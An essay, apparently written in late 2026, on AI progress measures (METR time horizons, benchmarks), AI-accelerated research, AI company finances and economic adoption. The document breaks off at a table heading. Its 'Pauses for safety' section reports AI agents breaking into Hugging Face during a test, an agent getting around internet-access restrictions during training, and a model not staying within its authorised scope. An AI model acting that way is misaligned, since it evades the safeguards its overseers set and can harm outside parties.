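All the main tools in this history need some preparation before they can tackle a new kind of problem, and some checking afterwards.

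| Tool | Work before the first answer | Checking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | State an objective, list the constraints and find every coefficient | The solver proves that the plan is best for the formulas, so an analyst checks the formulas |
| Expert system | Interview specialists and write the rules | An engineer reads the list of rules that the program used |
| Non-deep machine learning | Collect hundreds or thousands of cases with known outcomes and choose features | An analyst counts the errors on cases held back from training |
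| Language model | Write a request and attach any documents it needs | The user reads, runs or looks up each answer |

Preparing a language model for a new problem may take a minute, whereas MYCIN's 475 rules took 20 person-years. A language model can also do much of the preparation for the older tools. If the manager of the two-product workshop described her machines in a paragraph, a current model could write the linear program and run a solver on it. But it could not detect that the profit on the first product had fallen to 15 unless someone gave it the new figure or access to the accounts. Nor could it have shown San Francisco's planners how landlords would respond to a change in rents, because nobody had measured that.

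Language models are harder to check. A lender who tests a credit model on 3,000 held-back loans learns roughly how often it will be wrong about similar customers, but a lawyer who asks a chatbot an unusual question has no such error rate to rely on. Thomas Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a Communications of the ACM column based on evidence from 2024, describes how the lawyer Steven Schwartz submitted a brief, written by ChatGPT, that cited nonexistent cases. When the other side challenged it, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made those up as well. Haigh concluded that, for anyone who cares about accuracy, checking ChatGPT's output is far more work than writing the answer from trusted sources.

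Whether he is right depends on the task. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, a model gets it right half the time, and the person does it herself whenever the model fails. If checking takes half an hour, she spends 2.5 hours on average and saves 1.5. If checking takes three hours, she spends five hours on average and would have done better to ignore the model. In general, trying the model first saves time only if

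time to check < chance of success × time to do the task yourself

This assumes that she catches every mistake and that writing the request takes no time. If checking takes longer than doing the task, as Haigh describes, even a model that was nearly always right would save her no time.

Programmers can check a model's work more easily than lawyers can, because they can run automatic tests on code in seconds. But code that passes its tests can still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems, because the code was of poor quality or broke a project's conventions.

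### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its staff collect tasks, most of them in software, and time skilled people on them or estimate how long people would take. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. Gary Marcus describes one of the harder tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph*, which is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. Human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete it.

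These estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks:

| Model | Developer | 50% time horizon, minutes | 95% range, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | OpenAI | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 320 | 170–729 |

In March 2026 METR revised its calculation, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. This change is small compared with the roughly 90-fold rise in less than three years.

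The speed of the trend is much less certain than its direction. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the slowest rate it grows 3.6-fold in a year, and at the fastest about 17-fold. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131, and GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes instead of 214. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take them.

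The same proportional increase in time horizon may not mean the same gain in ability at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people about 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early rise in METR's chart may have come from models moving quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range.

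The research group Epoch AI instead uses a single score, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, though the earliest data are very uncertain. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the rise at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models not trained to reason this way improved by only 6 points a year.

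In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 post, the writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point rise on Epoch's index goes with a doubling of METR's 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This is close to METR's own estimate since 2023, but forecasters fitted the rule to METR's models, so the agreement partly results from that fit.

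### How quickly the tests ran out

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system at the time scored 0.5 percent. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent, and on 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that passes the state of the game to a model and manages its memory. The 62.7 percent score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies, while the 99.9 percent score came from a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The first score is better for comparing models, and the second is a reasonable measure of what a well-equipped system could do in September. By either score,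 the test went from nearly impossible to mostly solved in less than six months.

METR has run short of hard tasks too. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

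Forecasters who worked closely with these tests were also surprised. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at METR revisited their own forecasts for 2026, made on 14 January. About a month later, the software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

A high test score is weak evidence that a model is useful. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension by 2018 but were useless for most tasks. Some benchmarks are also faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. It found that at least 59 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.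 The faulty tests make models look worse than they are and the earlier exposure makes them look better, so even a rising score on this benchmark is hard to interpret.

### Where reliability lags

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. At 80 percent success, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports, it was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR's curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task length rises. Two points fix such a curve, so these two figures imply the rest:

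| Chance of success | Task length for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes (METR) |
| 80% | 27 minutes (METR) |
| 90% | about 7 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 95% | about 2 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 7 seconds (extrapolated) |

The last three rows are only rough, because a few badly written tasks could hide a 99 percent success rate, and Fithian's results show that the straight line fits poorly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. But even the measured horizon at 80 percent success is less than a tenth of the one people usually quote. A company can use the longer horizon if it can easily discard failures, but it needs the shorter one if it acts on every answer.

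METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves working with or competing against others, and few tasks limit resources or penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. That goes too far, since a model that could not finish these tasks would be unlikely to finish messier ones. But success on METR's tasks is not enough to show that a model can do a job.

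Figures from inside AI companies give a better idea of the gap's size. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their researchers' use of AI. He found that the models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He calculated that projecting Epoch's index onto METR's scale gave a horizon 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data.

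Part of this 33-fold gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while someone who already knows a project may work up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a gap of about threefold. If the full gap stayed constant, the forecasts would only come true later, by about 20 months, since 33-fold is five doublings at one every four months. More seriously, Naam found that the gap grew between June and October 2026. If that continues, rapid progress on benchmarks will not lead to equally rapid progress at work, even after a delay. However, the data cover only five months at one company, and researchers may have given the models harder tasks as they came to trust them.

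METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

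The difference may come from how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. At least for their fastest gains, language models therefore depend on a clear measure of success, much like the condition Recht gives for optimisation.

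### Three sceptical readings

Haigh's column closes a series on the history of AI whose main theme, he writes, is disappointment. But he sees differences between the present boom and earlier ones. He describes twentieth-century AI as mostly academic, funded by governments and rarely used outside the laboratory, and today's as mostly commercial, funded by investors and widely used by large technology companies. He also grants that neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another during the 2010s.

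Haigh's doubts concern chatbots. To test whether ChatGPT could reason, he altered the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game-show contestant should switch doors after the host reveals a goat. In one of his six versions, the host opens the door hiding the car. ChatGPT still advised switching to another closed door, and it gave similarly bad advice on the other five. Haigh inferred that it was imitating explanations of the familiar puzzle, and he doubted that systems that build text one word at a time would produce new ideas.

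Later results have made much of this outdated. A model that could only imitate familiar puzzles should do badly on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are unfamiliar by design. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI has also since helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Haigh's description of language models as useful mostly as predictive text for programmers is out of date too. His point about the effort of checking still holds wherever there is no quick test. His forecast that investors will be disappointed even if the technology succeeds also still holds, because he bases it on railways and the internet, not on weaknesses in chatbots.

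In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in Science in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that a language model is a way of using what other people have already written, and that people should stop thinking of it as an intelligent agent in the making. They group it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number that any of them can act on. A language model likewise condenses a vast amount of text, losing some of the detail.

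On this view, the range of language models is real but has precedents, since print also served almost every subject. The comparison does not predict a bust, because print and markets lasted and changed who held power and who could find things out. The comparison fits a chatbot answering questions better than a system that spends hours writing and testing a program, because reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts as well as from human text. The four could answer that people still set the goals and built the tests. Higher scores make "summary of existing text" a less complete description of language models, but they do not refute the four's argument, which is about how societies take up the technology.

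In May 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, joined the computer scientist Ernest Davis in mocking a forecast that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take people over an hour. Nine months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, so their mockery looks misplaced for software. But the forecast covered the messiest tasks of all kinds, and nobody has shown that it came true.

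A year later, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* concentrated on reliability. He argued that 50 percent is a low bar, that METR's graph covers only software, and that much of the recent gain probably came from adding conventional tools, such as programs that run and verify code, rather than from larger models. The figures from OpenAI and Google support him on reliability, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can affect its results. But his argument about tools is mainly an objection to investors who expect larger models alone to continue the trend, because a customer with a working program has little reason to care which part of the system produced it.

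### AI that speeds up AI research

Language models can write much of the code and run many of the experiments used to develop their successors. Linear programs could not improve linear programming in this way, although optimisation did help engineers design the chips that ran them. If each generation of language models speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate in a way that no earlier computing boom allowed. AI researchers call the extreme case recursive self-improvement.

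Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, and the share that Claude led does not measure how much it sped up the research. Anthropic had also set a threshold at which AI would speed up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and planned to tighten security before reaching it. According to Rodriguez, the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold.

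METR investigated this claim inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI. On a simple reading, without AI's help a doubled pace would have been only about 1.2 times the old one.

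Outsiders can check little of this. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by how much.

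There are other reasons for caution about the acceleration. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Naam points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the gain to higher spending and other inputs. The evidence for acceleration also depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that reading out.

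Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but a large personal gain can coexist with a modest one for the company. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the total time falls to

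0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

and the pace doubles. Even if AI then did that 55 percent instantly, the pace would rise only to 2.2 times the original. To go further, it would have to take over some of the other 45 percent.

Faster research also does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 30 percent faster. If each also requires 20 percent more research than the last, the next two take 11.1 and 10.2 months, and progress accelerates. If each requires 50 percent more, the next two take 13.8 and 16 months, and progress slows even though AI helps more each time. METR saw no evidence of obstacles that would halt progress over the following year but said it was not confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

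METR has tested AI's research ability more openly on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, with each further 1 percent taking roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR estimated that even the best model was more cost-effective than human researchers only for budgets up to about $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

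These models were weaker than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October, so the contest may understate what its researchers now get from AI. Still, the result is consistent with what the researchers told METR, that AI mostly assists their research and does not yet carry it out alone. People still do work such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Models have improved least at this, and a wrong choice may take months to discover.

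## Money, adoption and output in the language-model boom

Language models bring in far more money than any earlier AI product, but technology companies spend several times that revenue on the data centres that run them. The spending will pay off only if customers find the models useful enough to pay much more for them in future.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

In late September 2026, Axios and Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was near $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion.

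According to an unnamed source in Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), the higher earlier estimate came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting. If a customer buys $100 of Anthropic's services through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts all $100 as revenue and pays Amazon about $16. OpenAI leaves out sales through such partners, so comparing the two companies' headline figures overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

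Anthropic's finances are also better documented than OpenAI's. Anthropic filed its accounts with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) give the main figures. OpenAI has not filed accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* took OpenAI's 2025 results from a leaked audited statement, and Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* used documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI's latest run rate comes from unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

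| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion (filed accounts) | $13.1 billion (leaked audited accounts) |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.1 billion (filed accounts) | $20.9 billion (leaked audited accounts) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (investor documents) |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion, adjusted (investor documents) |
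| Latest run rate | $81 billion, end of October (company statement) | $50 billion, end of November (unnamed sources) |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of the loss was an accounting charge on notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accountants record that rise as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

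Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. A company that grows by 47 percent every quarter becomes almost five times as large in a year, though the press called the third-quarter figure a slowdown. OpenAI's run rate stayed flat in October and November and ended nearly 20 percent below the company's forecast. People familiar with the matter attributed this to the cool reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Two flat months may mean little, but OpenAI's plans require rapid growth.

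OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies roughly 1.2 billion weekly users. Google claims a billion users for its chatbot, Gemini. But its managers admitted that Gemini and AI-written answers do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

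### Spending compared with the telecom boom

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January.

American telecom companies spent about $120 billion at the peak of their boom in 2000, by common estimates, and took in nearly $300 billion. The table uses a US GDP of roughly $10 trillion for 2000 and $32 trillion for 2026.

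| | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom capital spending, 2000 | $120 billion | 1.2% |
| Telecom revenue, 2000 | nearly $300 billion | 2.9% |
| Four largest firms' capital spending, 2026 | $730 billion | 2.3% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, third quarter × 4 | $108 billion | 0.3% |
| Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud revenue, third quarter × 4 | $440 billion | 1.4% |

The four firms are spending almost seven times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas telecom companies spent less than half of their own revenue. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most telecom revenue came from ordinary telephone calls, and the four firms' older businesses also use the new data centres. Much cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI, and some of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

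The $730 billion also includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres outside the United States. But nearly half of it would have to be spent abroad or on other uses for the rest to be as small a share of GDP as telecom's. The total also leaves out other builders, such as SpaceX, which planned to invest $88 billion in 2026.

### Chips that age faster than fibre

Unlike fibre, AI chips lose value within a few years, because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Suppose 60 percent of the year's $730 billion buys chips and servers, and the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last 20 years.

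| Useful life of the chips | Yearly cost of one year's spending |
|---|---|
| 20 years, as if they were fibre | $37 billion |
| 6 years | $88 billion |
| 3 years | $161 billion |

Each further year of spending at this rate adds the same amount again until the oldest chips go out of use. Large technology companies mostly assume in their accounts that chips last five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that two or three years would be more realistic. Owners reply that they still rent out much older chips, which they can do as long as computing is scarce.

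A bust would therefore leave less behind than the telecom crash did. The buyer of a bankrupt data centre would get a building and a power connection, but would have only a few years to profit from the chips. For the same reason, a glut of chips would clear sooner.

### Who would bear the losses

The telecom companies that failed had borrowed heavily. The four largest AI investors have paid mainly from their own profits, but those profits now barely cover their investments. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish article on their accounts, reports that they invested $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion from operations. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Only Microsoft had cash left after its investments in the third quarter.

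Further growth will depend more on lenders and shareholders. Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the large data-centre companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

AI developers have also promised to buy computing for years ahead. Anthropic had only $6.2 billion of debt at the end of September, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts its spending commitments at $900.9 billion, about half of which falls before the end of 2030. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current run rate. If OpenAI could not pay, much of the loss would fall on the companies that had built data centres for it and on their lenders.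 Alphabet could use its advertising profits to cover a large loss, but a specialist firm that had borrowed against a single contract might not survive one.

Some suppliers also invest in their customers. If a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which then spends the money on that maker's chips, the maker reports $10 billion of sales even though no user of AI has paid anything. Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD were among a group that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public. Anthropic buys computing systems from several of them. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which owns a large stake in the company.

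In the telecom boom, equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products, and lost much of it when the customers failed. Selling shares to a supplier is safer for the customer, because it never has to repay the money. But Anthropic may also issue up to $42 billion of notes to the chip company Broadcom, which would be closer to Lucent's loans. Suppliers' funding of their own customers explains only part of the boom, since Anthropic's customers paid it $33 billion in nine months.

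### Warnings of a bubble

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others, but also credited AI investment with supporting world growth. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures after the main indices had fallen by 4 to 6 percent in three months.

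Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, compared AI with Edison's electricity and the dot-com boom in a speech summarised in HeadTopics' *แบงก์ชาติอังกฤษเตือนฟองสบู่หุ้น AI ความเสี่ยงระบบการเงินโลก* (2026). Electricity and the internet were very useful, but investors had to wait years for adequate profits. If AI's returns also arrive later than the market expects, he said, share prices could fall sharply.

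Investors have already changed their minds abruptly. The four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). A few weeks later, the company raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. Its shares briefly fell below the offer price, but by early December they were 45 percent above it.

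People who doubt that AI is a bubble usually argue that demand for computing exceeds supply. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year and Microsoft's grew by 48 percent. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Anthropic told investors that computing bought at short notice cost it significantly more than computing under contracts of several years, as one would expect in a shortage. In 2002, by contrast, most long-distance fibre was unused.

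This is good evidence that the data centres are busy, but weaker evidence that they will pay for themselves. OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter and took in $10 billion, so investors covered more than half of its costs. If they stopped funding it, part of the demand for computing would disappear. Competition is also pushing prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which helped its customers but not the people who had paid for the chips.

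### Adoption and output

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Most American businesses are small, so the share of workers at businesses that use AI is probably higher.

Adoption has gone further among large companies. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). But $100,000 is only 0.001 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks,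 up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of surveyed firms reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37 percent.

The effects of AI should appear first in software, because models are best at programming. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. On those figures, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some releases may have become larger or better, but MIT Sloan, which described the work in September 2026, reported that downloads had not risen correspondingly. A more likely explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and find customers.

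Even large gains in some firms would be hard to detect in national statistics. If businesses producing 22 percent of output each became 5 percent more productive over three years, national productivity would rise by 1.1 percent over that period, or less than 0.4 points a year. American output per hour grew by about 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and 2025, faster than in the decade before the pandemic but slower than in the computer revival of 1995–2004. The improvement began before many firms used language models, so the models cannot explain all of it. Supporters of the J-curve would expect the gains to come later, because firms are still paying for training and reorganisation. Building data centres adds to measured investment at once, whether or not they make anybody more productive.

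### Jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford use payroll records to track employment in jobs that language models can partly do, such as programming and customer service. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their original 2025 study compared jobs within the same firm, so a general hiring freeze could not explain the gap. Employment had not fallen similarly among older workers in the same occupations.

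Critics suggest other causes, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and overhiring by many technology firms during the pandemic. A comparison within firms removes the effect of a freeze on all hiring, but not the effect of a freeze that falls mainly on junior programmers.

Studies of whole workforces have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but by 2024 their earnings and hours had hardly changed. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale and the Brookings Institution found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

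Both sets of findings can be correct. If young workers in exposed jobs make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall among them amounts to about 0.4 percent of all jobs. But the Danish and Yale studies mostly cover a period before capable agents, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

The expense of AI may also lead companies to cut jobs. Microsoft announced 4,800 job cuts and offered voluntary departure to as many as 60,000 employees while it was spending $45 billion a quarter on equipment. But Alphabet spent more and increased its staff by 7.7 percent.

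### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the critics of predictive decisions about individuals, offer a general account of why output lags so far behind invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies but did so gradually. They distinguish several steps that people tend to run together:

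- invention, in which researchers develop a new method or a more capable model;
- application, in which companies turn it into products reliable enough for a particular use;
- adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work, and laws and professional rules change with them.

Fast invention does not necessarily speed up adoption. Hospitals, banks and courts need evidence that a system is safe, which takes time to collect, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's sepsis alarm as an example of what happens without it. They also distinguish between how many people use a tool and how much they use it, citing an estimate that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They expect AI's full economic effects to take decades, as those of electric motors did.

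A strong reply is that language models can do some of the work of adoption themselves. A factory owner had to rebuild before benefiting much from unit drive, but a firm can start using a model on the computers it already has. A capable agent could connect the firm's databases, write the missing software and train the staff. New firms could also build around AI from the start and take customers from those that adapt slowly. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project add in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI companies can adopt a new model immediately. If AI speeds up research there, its abilities could grow enormously before most hospitals have changed anything.

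The disagreement depends largely on what slows adoption. AI can overcome a shortage of programmers, but a better model may help very little if the law requires a physician to read each scan or a manager is reluctant to take the blame for an error. The evidence so far partly fits both accounts. Anthropic's revenue rose about 12-fold between 2024 and 2025, and in the first nine months of 2026 it was about seven times the total for 2025. Factories adopted electric motors far more slowly. But Mint attributes the growth mostly to Anthropic's coding tool, and even in coding, software releases have lagged behind coding activity. AI is still some way from meeting Hanson's 2016 test of large revenues across a very wide range of applications.

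### Pauses for safety

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

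These pauses differed from a bust because the companies had the money and customers to continue but chose to hold back. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the quarter of its August pause, and spending on data centres set a record. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. A gap between releases in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the technology has stopped improving or that investors have lost interest.

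A pause can still have financial effects. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and a company short of money might describe its cutbacks as caution. One way to tell the difference is to check whether it keeps buying computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to pace its progress, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it will not slow down alone. If governments or the companies together enforced such a slowdown for several years, it could cause a bust, because revenue might grow too slowly to cover existing commitments even if customers wanted better models and researchers knew how to build them.

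## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they predict

There were eight computing booms before language models, counting business computers and the internet as two booms, and early symbolic AI and expert systems as another two. In the table's "kind of bust" column, "funding" means that spending fell, "standing" means that the field lost prestige, and "forecasts" means that predictions about its effect on society failed.

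| Case | Promise | What the tool needed | Kind of bust | What survived | Years to routine use |
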